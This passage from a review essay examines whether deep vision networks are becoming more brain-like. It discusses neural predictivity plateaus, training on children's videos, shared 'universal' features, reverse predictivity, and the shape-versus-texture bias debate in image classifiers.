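The recordings have weaknesses too. Brain-Score's main IT data set, from 2015, consists of responses to greyscale pictures of computer-rendered objects, which are unlike the photographs that networks learn from. The paper in which Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues first reported the decline, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), used colour photographs instead, but only 14 for each of two monkeys. The team cut these into about 4,000 patches for one monkey and 1,100 for the other, one for each point of gaze, and predicted the response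 to each patch. These patches contain much less variety than thousands of separate photographs would. The neurons, fewer than a hundred, came from areas that respond strongly to faces, although they also responded to other objects.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) have since tested the trend on newer recordings in a larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They used eight data sets, including spikes from monkeys and fMRI, scalp recordings and magnetic recordings from people. One of the monkey data sets covers 22,248 pictures, and the largest fMRI set covers about 70,000 across eight people. They fitted curves to the earlier 600 networks, then checked the curves against networks left out of the fit. These included DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from huge collections of unlabelled photographs, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

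The match between networks and the brain levelled off in every kind of recording, and the networks left out of the fitting followed the same curves. More accurate networks still matched the brain slightly better, but the gains shrank as accuracy rose. That comparison covered only networks trained on ImageNet or EcoSet, so it doesn't directly test the most accurate networks, on which the reported decline depends. Many data sets now support the plateau, but the evidence for a decline is narrower and more open to other explanations.

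The height of the plateau depends partly on the method. Gokce and colleagues found that the same network's score kept rising as they used more pictures to fit the linear mapping. Their curves level off at around 0.8 for the largest fMRI data set and above 0.9 for the newer monkey recordings. For four other data sets, the curves reach 1, but only by extrapolation. The 0.48 in the earlier study is therefore not a fixed limit on how much of the brain's activity a network can predict. But fitting the mapping better does not change the trend across networks or make any network's own representation more like the brain's.

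They also tried training networks on brain recordings alongside the usual task. In a small vision transformer, this raised the average match from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Gains from one data set usually carried over to others, even between monkeys and people. The researchers infer that the training signal, rather than the architecture alone, limits the match. The gain is too small to show how much the match could improve with better training.

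The most favourable recent evidence for continued convergence comes from Meta. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch and compared them with fMRI recordings from eight people. Four sizes of the network learned from the same 1.7 billion photographs:

| Weights in the network | Average correlation with brain activity |
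|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

These correlations are low because they are averaged over many parts of the brain and not corrected for noise. The best single location reached about 0.45 in the largest DINOv3 network, which has 7 billion weights. The increases are statistically reliable and occur mostly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. But each row has roughly four times as many weights as the one above it, and the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. The 7-billion-weight network also reached half its final score within the first 2 per cent of training. Larger networks are more brain-like, as Raugel and colleagues emphasise, but their numbers also fit a flattening curve.

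One study trained three identical networks on 10 million pictures each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more similar to the brain with training, and the one trained on ordinary photographs improved most. The similarity therefore seems to come partly from regularities found in almost any picture and partly from training on the kinds of scene that people see.

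Even a steadily rising score for predicting neural responses would leave doubt about whether networks are becoming more like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that as vision models grow, their predictions may improve while the way they process images becomes less like the brain's.

### Learning from video

Monkeys and children learn to see in a moving world, whereas most of these networks learned from still photographs. Linsley and colleagues suspect that this difference causes much of the mismatch, and propose large-scale training on realistic, changing scenes. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this idea.

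In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys as they watched 300-millisecond videos. Networks trained on still pictures predicted the early part of the response well, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds, but did much worse on the late part, from about 480 to 570. Networks trained on video did modestly better on the late part, but recurrent networks trained on still pictures did not, so processing the same input repeatedly was not enough to improve the late predictions.

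The researchers then tested whether the video networks and IT represented motion in the same way. They trained a decoder to read out the direction of an object's motion from responses to ordinary videos, then tested it on versions in which random dots replaced the object and its surroundings but moved as the originals had. The decoder still worked on activity from IT, but its accuracy fell to chance on activity from the networks, including those trained on video. Those networks had tracked motion through changes in how things looked, while IT also carried information about motion that did not depend on appearance. The networks' better predictions of late responses had hidden this difference.

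Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, went further towards natural experience. They used 868 hours of video, roughly three months of waking life, from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network receives one full frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, and must predict the remaining patches. To do this well, it has to combine what objects look like in the first frame with how they have moved.

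The researchers measured the network's neural predictivity on human fMRI and monkey spikes, then did the same for a network of the same design trained on its standard videos. Across the higher visual areas, training on the children's videos lowered the best score by 2.1 per cent for a network with 170 million weights and by 1.5 per cent for one with a billion. The same change of training data lowered the score of V-JEPA2, a video network from Meta, by 10.4 per cent. A network can therefore match the visual cortex well without training on a vast and varied collection from the internet, provided the learning method suits the data.

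The children's videos still gave a slightly worse match than the standard ones, so this experiment provides no evidence that realistic experience raises the plateau. It also does not fully test the proposal by Linsley and colleagues, who expect the benefits to appear only at a much larger scale. The brain recordings were responses to still pictures, so they may not reflect what the network gained from learning about motion.

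The network learned to judge depth, follow movement and separate one object from another, all without labels. Its activity could predict responses in the higher visual areas, although its training had not required it to group objects by kind, such as dogs with other dogs. Aw and colleagues note that their work leaves open how children acquire semantic concepts, such as named kinds of object.

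## Which of a network's features does the brain share?

A score for a whole network averages over thousands of features, so a middling score could mean that every feature matches the brain moderately well, or that a few match it closely and the rest barely match. If a few features account for the match, it matters what they encode and whether the network relies on them to classify pictures.

### Features that recur across networks

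Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored more than 200,000 features one at a time. They used principal components as features rather than single units, because many units in a layer respond alike. Principal component analysis replaces a layer's units with uncorrelated dimensions, each a weighted sum of units, and ranks them by how much the layer's activity varies along them.

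They gave every dimension two scores. For universality, they took another network's activity and tried to predict the dimension's value for each picture by ridge regression, testing on held-out pictures. They repeated this with every other network in the set:

universality = median(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₘ)

Here *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the dimension's actual values and those predicted from network *j*. Brain similarity is the mean of eight such correlations, with the other networks replaced by fMRI recordings from eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. A dimension that every other network or brain shares would score close to 1.

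They did this for four sets of networks, then correlated the two scores across dimensions. They also calculated the correlation after controlling for each dimension's rank, because high-variance dimensions tend to be easier to predict from anything.

| Networks in the set | Dimensions | Correlation between the two scores | Controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one design, trained from different random weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
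| 19 designs trained on the same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 networks of one design, trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained networks | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions in the trained networks scored near 0 on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Hardly any matched the brain well without also recurring across networks, so the brain seldom shared features that depended on one architecture or task.

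The untrained networks had the highest correlation. They also share dimensions, because random filters respond in similar ways to the same photographs. But their most universal dimensions matched the brain much less well than those of trained networks, and mainly encoded coarse gradients of light and dark. In a late layer of the trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. The geometry of these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with the geometry of the photographs' captions, as encoded by a language model. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00.

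This is better evidence for convergence than a high overall score, because it identifies shared features that arise from training and relate to meaning. But it does not rule out the texture explanation. Before the analysis, Chen and Bonner reduced each filter's output to its strongest response anywhere in the picture, which discards the layout. A dimension that separates animals from food might therefore do so by whole shapes or by a texture such as fur.

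How large the shared group looks also depends on the measure. When Chen and Bonner cut each network down to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its match with the brain under RSA stayed about the same or rose slightly. But RSA depends mostly on the dimensions with the highest variance, which tend to include the universal ones. The brain uses many more dimensions than this. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) found that the variance of human responses to natural scenes falls off gradually, as a power law, across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. According to the study's 2024 preprint, different people share these dimensions. A handful of dimensions can therefore produce nearly all of a network's RSA score while covering little of what human brains have in common.

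A larger survey, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), described each of 162 networks by 50 dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across networks were good predictors of activity in monkey IT and of people's judgements about which objects are alike. But universality depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network in a set learned to count red pixels, that feature would score as universal. Their own networks were all conventional designs trained on natural photographs.

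### Predicting the network from the brain

Because a fitted mapping can ignore network features that the brain lacks, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the usual test in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026). They used the responses of IT neurons in macaques to predict the activity of each unit in a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures used in the study included 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other stylised forms.

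Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that IT could not predict. Electrodes sample only a small number of neurons, while the experimenter can read every unit in the network, but the small sample does not by itself produce this asymmetry. When Muzellec and Kar made the same comparison between monkeys, each monkey's IT predicted the other's about equally well.

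The control does not rule out that a network devotes many units to a feature that only a few IT neurons encode. A sample of neurons could miss that feature, and the units would then seem to have no counterpart in IT. In that case the network and IT would share the feature but differ in how much of each is devoted to it.

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". The common units were more useful for predicting behaviour. In an earlier abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they report that the best-predicted units accounted better than the worst-predicted ones for how well both people and macaques told objects apart. Similarly, the IT neurons that other monkeys' IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour. The common units are therefore the part of the network most relevant to human-like recognition, although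 units that carry a lot of information about object identity might be both easier to predict from IT and better at predicting behaviour for that reason alone.

Training can reduce the asymmetry. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained one kind of convolutional network without labels and added a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. The share of variance in the network's units that IT neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The harmonic mean of that share and the share of variance in IT that the network explains rose from about 20 to 31 per cent.

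Kostousov and colleagues' combined scores imply that *F* fell at the same time from around half or more to about a third, though their paper describes the loss as modest. The network became more symmetrical partly by losing features that IT could not predict, and partly by becoming a worse predictor of IT.

Reverse prediction can also distinguish networks that the usual test cannot. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a network with a brain in both directions, using the kind of mapping that best relates one animal's brain to another's. On human fMRI data, predicting the brain from the networks hardly separated them, but predicting the networks from the brain clearly favoured those whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the cortex do. Thobani and colleagues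 acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons may affect this direction of the test.

### Do networks agree with monkeys or with each other?

Two observers can be equally good at telling boats from cars and still differ on which pictures are borderline and which are obvious. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) measured agreement about individual pictures, using the activity of 100 V4 and IT neurons from each of two monkeys and of the last layer before the output in a range of networks. The pictures showed eight kinds of object, 400 of each.

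For every pair of categories, the researchers reduced each observer's activity to 25 dimensions, then found the line through that space that best separated the two categories. A picture's position along the line is its decision variable. Boats far towards the boat end are easy to classify, while those near the middle are ambiguous. The researchers then correlated the positions that two observers' activity gave to pictures of the same category, and corrected the result for noise. They compared pictures within a category so that two observers would not score well merely because both could tell boats from cars.

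| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger data sets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The ordinary networks agreed with one another about as much as the two monkeys agreed with each other, but every group of networks agreed much less with the monkeys. Among the 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones agreed less with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). This result uses a different measure from Linsley and colleagues' and is further evidence for the decline they reported. But it comes from the 2015 recordings of responses to computer-rendered objects, which have the weaknesses already described.

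The robust networks matter most for the debate about convergence. Despite their different architectures, they agreed with one another more than the two monkeys did, but they didn't agree any more closely with the monkeys. Convergence among AI systems is therefore not by itself evidence that they are converging on what primates represent. A shared training method can lead different designs to the same solution, which may not be the one the brain uses.

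Earlier studies had reported a stronger version of this result, in which networks make the same mistakes far more consistently than people do. Qian and colleagues reanalysed some of those data and traced much of the effect to how the studies had converted the networks' outputs into a small set of answers. The conversion biased the networks towards the same answers. With a different conversion, the extreme agreement largely disappeared.

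Their finding about robust networks seems to conflict with the experiment by Prince and colleagues, in which a robust network was much better than an ordinary one at predicting how altered pictures would change a neuron's firing. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also reports evidence in favour of robust networks. But these experiments alter a picture slightly to test which small changes a system is sensitive to, while decision variables compare hundreds of separate pictures. A network could therefore resemble the brain in its sensitivity to small changes without resembling it in its decision variables.

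The monkey figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals. It was 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for IT alone, so individual monkeys also differ considerably in IT, the stage where object identity is easiest to read out.

### Holding networks to the standard of another brain

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general standard that a network's internal activity should be as hard to distinguish from a brain's as one individual's brain activity is from another's. Networks already meet this standard on some measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second videos. With a fitted linear mapping, the best networks predicted one person's activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area.

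The researchers then applied a stricter test. V1 in one person resembles V1 in another most closely, V2 somewhat less, and higher areas less still. Each area has its own profile of resemblance to the others, and these profiles were very consistent from person to person. A network layer that works like V1 should have V1's profile. If it predicts the higher areas as well as it predicts V1, it probably contains a broad mixture of features, from which a subset can be fitted to any of these areas.

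Every network's profile matched human brains less closely than human brains matched each other. The networks with the highest ordinary scores were often not the best on this test. Meta's V-JEPA video networks led the ordinary ranking but did poorly on this test in most areas. These comparisons used RSA, which doesn't fit weights, so fitting cannot explain why the networks fell short.

Another approach examines which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. The researchers split each person's repeats into halves and looked for dimensions of the response that one half could reliably predict in the other. Predictions from another person's brain recovered 96 per cent of the most reliable dimension, and a reliability-weighted average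 of 87 per cent across the ten most reliable.

The same analysis covered four network designs, both trained and untrained. In 29 comparisons, the trained and untrained versions of a design predicted the brain almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. In 21 of these, the trained version recovered clearly more of the reliable dimensions, by a wider gap than in 90 per cent of comparisons between human brains that made equally accurate predictions.

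This result supports the case for convergence, because training had added something brain-like that the accuracy score did not reflect. But Nakamura and colleagues studied only V1 to V4, so their result is not direct evidence about the later areas where object categories become easy to read out.

Two systems that agree about individual pictures may still encode changes between pictures differently. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) tests this by comparing fMRI recordings from five people with activity in three networks. For a property such as animacy (how alive a thing looks), a separate network supplies the direction in which pictures become more animate. Fitted mappings then convert a step in that direction into an expected change in brain activity, Δ*B*, and an expected change in the tested network's activity, Δ*M*. Another fitted mapping, *T*, translates brain activity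 into network activity. If both systems encode the change in the same way, *T*(Δ*B*) should equal Δ*M*.

The score is the average size of *T*(Δ*B*) − Δ*M*, divided by its average size when the pairs are shuffled at random. Kamitani also computes it in the opposite direction, from network to brain, and averages the two. A score of 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance. Animacy had the best score, 0.39, and ranked first in all five people. The other five main properties scored between 0.52 and 0.72, and an object's real size was the worst of the five. What things are made of, and whether a person could hold or ride them, scored about 0.73.

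These last properties are central to how people think about objects, since a cup is largely a thing to hold and drink from. The uneven scores suggest that networks and brains share the broad division between animals and other things more than these further distinctions. Even the animacy score may partly reflect visual features, because animals in photographs tend to have fur, faces and curved outlines. Because another network defines each direction, the test covers only changes that that network can represent.

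### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made the broadest claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people perceive is a shadow of an underlying reality. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are projections of the same world, and a learner that models either one well enough will recover the same structure. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction about the summaries a mind uses rather than the geometry of its activity.

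Huh and colleagues' main evidence was that more competent vision networks had more similar geometries, and that better language models had geometries closer to those of vision networks, even though the language models had learned only from text. But the agreement was limited. The language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how often an item has the same nearest neighbours in two networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

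Visual cortex offers a further test of the hypothesis that capable learners come to share a model of reality, since no one designed it or chose its training data. Kostousov and colleagues note that networks trained without neural data still predict the responses of neurons, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true. The universal dimensions also fit the hypothesis, but Chen and Bonner offer two explanations for them. Networks and brains may have learned the real causes of what they see, such as objects, materials and lighting. Or they may have found an efficient way to encode the statistics of natural images, which is how theories of efficient coding already explain why so many visual systems detect edges. Only the first explanation supports the hypothesis.

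*Only Brains Align with Brains* raises the second possibility as a criticism of the argument from convergence, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions and so should make capable systems more alike. If networks and brains share only a general-purpose code for natural images, there may be many ways to use that code to solve a task, and further gains in accuracy can make a network's use of it less like the brain's. Qian and colleagues found that more accurate networks agreed less with the brain, which is what we would expect if this criticism is right and is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the convergence hypothesis. A defender could answer that ImageNet is too narrow a task to force convergence. However, the networks in their study that were trained on larger and more varied data matched the brain no better, though most of these were still image classifiers.

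### Is there a shared core?

A natural interpretation of these results is that networks and brains share a core of features and differ in the rest. Chen and Bonner's results support this most directly, since the features that recur across networks are the ones that people share, and discarding the others does not reduce the match under RSA. Reverse predictivity supports it from the brain's side, and also finds that the shared features are the ones most closely connected with behaviour.

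The evidence for a clear boundary around the core, and for close agreement inside it, is weaker than the word "core" suggests. Many of Chen and Bonner's dimensions have intermediate scores for both universality and brain similarity. Kostousov and colleagues define common units as the fifth of units that IT predicts best, a cut-off on a continuous scale. Even after the training meant to help, IT explained at most 45 per cent of the variance in those units.

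The decision variables are harder to reconcile with this reading. Qian and colleagues kept only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each network and each monkey. Universal dimensions tend to have high variance, so this small space should contain much of any shared core. Yet the networks' rankings of which boats were most boat-like differed from the monkeys' rankings far more than the two monkeys' rankings differed from each other. Networks and monkeys may encode many of the same features but combine them differently to separate categories.

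That distinction matters because concepts depend on how a system uses its features as well as on which features it has. The classifier that learned to identify wolves by the snow in the image may still have had good features for ears and muzzles. Decision variables also don't directly show how a network classifies images, because the researchers fitted the dividing lines themselves instead of using the network's own outputs.

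Recording conditions may also make the shared part look more important than it is. In most of the monkey experiments, the animals looked at pictures without performing a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT less well when monkeys were performing a recognition task, and that the drop was much larger for the later response, from 170 to 200 milliseconds, than for the first 100 milliseconds. Yet activity recorded during the task predicted which pictures the monkeys would get right better than activity recorded during passive viewing did.

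## Do networks go by texture where people go by shape?

Even if networks and primates share many features, they may rely on different ones to identify an object. Ordinary photographs seldom reveal this difference, because an object's shape and texture nearly always point to the same answer. The best-known attempt to separate the two used pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin.

### A cat in elephant skin

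In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. For animals, the textures were patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface pattern, so the researchers used pictures crowded with bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly.

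They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's activity matches the layout of one picture and the texture of another. This gave 1,280 images, including 1,200 "cue-conflict" images with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. When people picked either the shape's category or the texture's, they picked the shape's 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks, all convolutional and trained on ImageNet, picked the shape's category much less often: 42.9 per cent of the time for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top label for the cat in elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

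To test whether networks rely on texture because of their design or their training, Geirhos and colleagues converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur kept its outline but not the texture of its fur, so texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when trained on the original photographs.

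The researchers also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's shape. It named the object within five guesses in 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a version trained and tested on the stylised ones did so in only 10 per cent. Training on ordinary ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the original scores describe an early generation of image networks. The experiment still matters because researchers use its images and score to compare newer networks.

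### What the score leaves out

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and chooses the shape's category for 200, the texture's for 600 and some other category for 200. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25 per cent. A second network chooses the shape for 48 images, the texture for 2 and something else for 950. Its shape bias is 48/50, or 96 per cent. That equals the human average, although the network recognised neither cue in 95 per cent of the images.

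Real scores also leave out many answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that a ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7 per cent of images and the texture for 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias of 19.5 per cent excludes the remaining 40 per cent of answers.

The shape-bias score also depends on which answers a network may give. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could give any label they had learned, they named the shape in 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent, on average. When the researchers considered only the benchmark's own categories, the same networks named the shape in 20 per cent of the same images and the texture in 30 per cent. Dividing the average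 for shape by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

Damaging a network can raise its measured shape bias. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in ResNets less and less precisely, from 32 bits down to 2, accuracy fell while shape bias rose. The networks had not become better at recognising shapes. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise when a network loses the ability to recognise textures.

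### Where the preference comes from

Convolution itself does not explain why networks favour texture, even though its small filters respond to local detail. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that had attention in place of every convolutional layer, and shape bias hardly differed, at 23.2 and 20.2 per cent respectively. This attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so local processing in general could still be a cause. The researchers also trained convolutional networks on large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so nothing in their design prevents them from using shape.

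Imitating the brain's architecture did not remove the preference for texture either. Hermann and colleagues tested three networks modelled on the ventral stream, and the one with the highest Brain-Score, CORnet-S, had a shape bias of only 20.3 per cent. We would expect this combination if texture accounts for much of a network's ability to predict neural activity.

The way networks see their training pictures matters more. In standard training, a network sees a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a crop often contains fur but seldom a whole outline. Always cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Hermann and colleagues then went back to random crops and added other changes one after another, with these results:

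| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Random noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64 per cent of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

These alterations resemble the changes in light and focus that people experience, and they made the network favour shape without any stylised pictures. They also lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points on ImageNet, where texture is useful.

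Training with labels may also cause networks to rely on texture. ImageNet's many breeds of dog often differ more in coat than in shape, so a network has to learn textures to tell them apart. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network without labels, by having it predict each picture's rotation, its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for ordinary training. Another label-free method, which distorted colours and blurred pictures, reached 37.0 per cent. But a network trained with labels on similarly altered pictures reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels.

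The last possible cause of the texture bias is training on still photographs. When an object moves, its outline moves against the background, which may draw a learner's attention to shape. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It used recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness, so it picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. An ordinary image network that learned to imitate one trained on these recordings moved much closer to the human shape bias. However, the recordings showed ImageNet photographs on a monitor, not solid objects moving through a scene. The experiment shows that emphasising edges favours shape, but it does not test whether seeing real motion would.

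### Scale, language and image generators

Some much larger networks have a stronger shape bias. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 21 per cent for a ResNet-50, 42 per cent for a large vision transformer trained on an extended version of ImageNet, and 87 per cent for a transformer with 22 billion weights trained on four billion images. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99 per cent. Because the networks differ in design, size and training data, we can't tell from these figures which of the three raised the shape bias.

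Training on language also seems to increase shape bias, but the measured bias depends on the phrases used in the test. CLIP, which learned from captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases that name each category. Using the same weights, Jaini and colleagues found a shape bias of 80 per cent with one phrase per category and 57 per cent when they averaged over 80 phrases.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested multimodal models, which combine an image network with a language model. When asked to choose the category that best described each image, the models had shape biases between about 53 and 74 per cent, well below the human 96 per cent. Where models were compared with their own image networks, most differed by only a few points, so the preference did not come mainly from the language model.

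Changing only the wording of the prompt could also move shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, and it was often easier to push a model towards texture than towards shape. People seem less flexible. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shapes and click on the texture's category, those people still showed a substantial shape bias. The multimodal models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

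The first networks to reach the human range were image generators, which Jaini and colleagues turned into classifiers. For two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to a test image and had the generator remove it once for each of 16 categories, using a prompt that named the category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original image as the answer. Imagen reached a shape bias of 99 per cent and Stable Diffusion 93. A third generator, Parti, which gave a probability for the image directly, reached 92.

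These results seemed to support researchers who have long argued that the brain recognises things by modelling how they produce the image on the retina. But Imagen had worked from images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether this explained Imagen's score. They blurred the images before giving them to an open version of CLIP, without retraining it, and its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent. Reducing the images to 64 by 64 pixels instead, as Imagen did, raised it to 91 per cent.

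Reduced resolution is a less convincing explanation for the other two generators. Parti received images of 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 by 512, both larger than the 224 by 224 of the original cue-conflict images. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training goal. They trained 11 versions of one network, giving weight *α* to modelling the pictures and 1 − *α* to predicting their labels. A mixture of the two goals produced the most human-like shape bias.

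Blurring images increases a network's shape bias simply because it removes the texture the network could otherwise use. Shape bias kept rising as Wolff and colleagues blurred the images more, even after the network's mistakes had begun to look less like people's. But they argue that the original comparison was unfair to networks. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second take in little of its fine detail, and the blur that worked best roughly matched this limit.

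Wolff and colleagues support this with a second measure, error consistency, which is 0 if two observers get the same images wrong no more often than chance predicts and 1 if they get exactly the same images wrong. Blurring raised the network's consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, while people averaged 0.43 with one another. Some of this gain may have come from blurring lowering the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the same as people's. Two observers can agree closely on errors only if they make similar numbers of them.

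### Were the networks really using texture?

A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet depend mainly on shape when they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore distinguish preference from reliance. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy survived. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture, and cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to weaken shape. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and kept the following percentages of their original accuracy:

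| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled on the finer grid. A network that went purely by texture should have coped well, because each square still contains its fur or metal. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Modern training removed much of this weakness without changing the network's design, and the vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people in nearly every condition.

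The experiment still shows a difference between people and the older networks. Smoothing away texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only about 2 per cent, so the network relied on texture much more than people did, even if it relied more on local shape than on texture. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without eliminating it. Shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

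The cue-conflict images may also have exaggerated the difference. Burgert and colleagues point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to work with. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which could have nudged them towards shape.

Kim and colleagues found that many of the images were unclear. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of the images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because the textures were hard to identify. This would also help explain why people told to go by texture did so badly.

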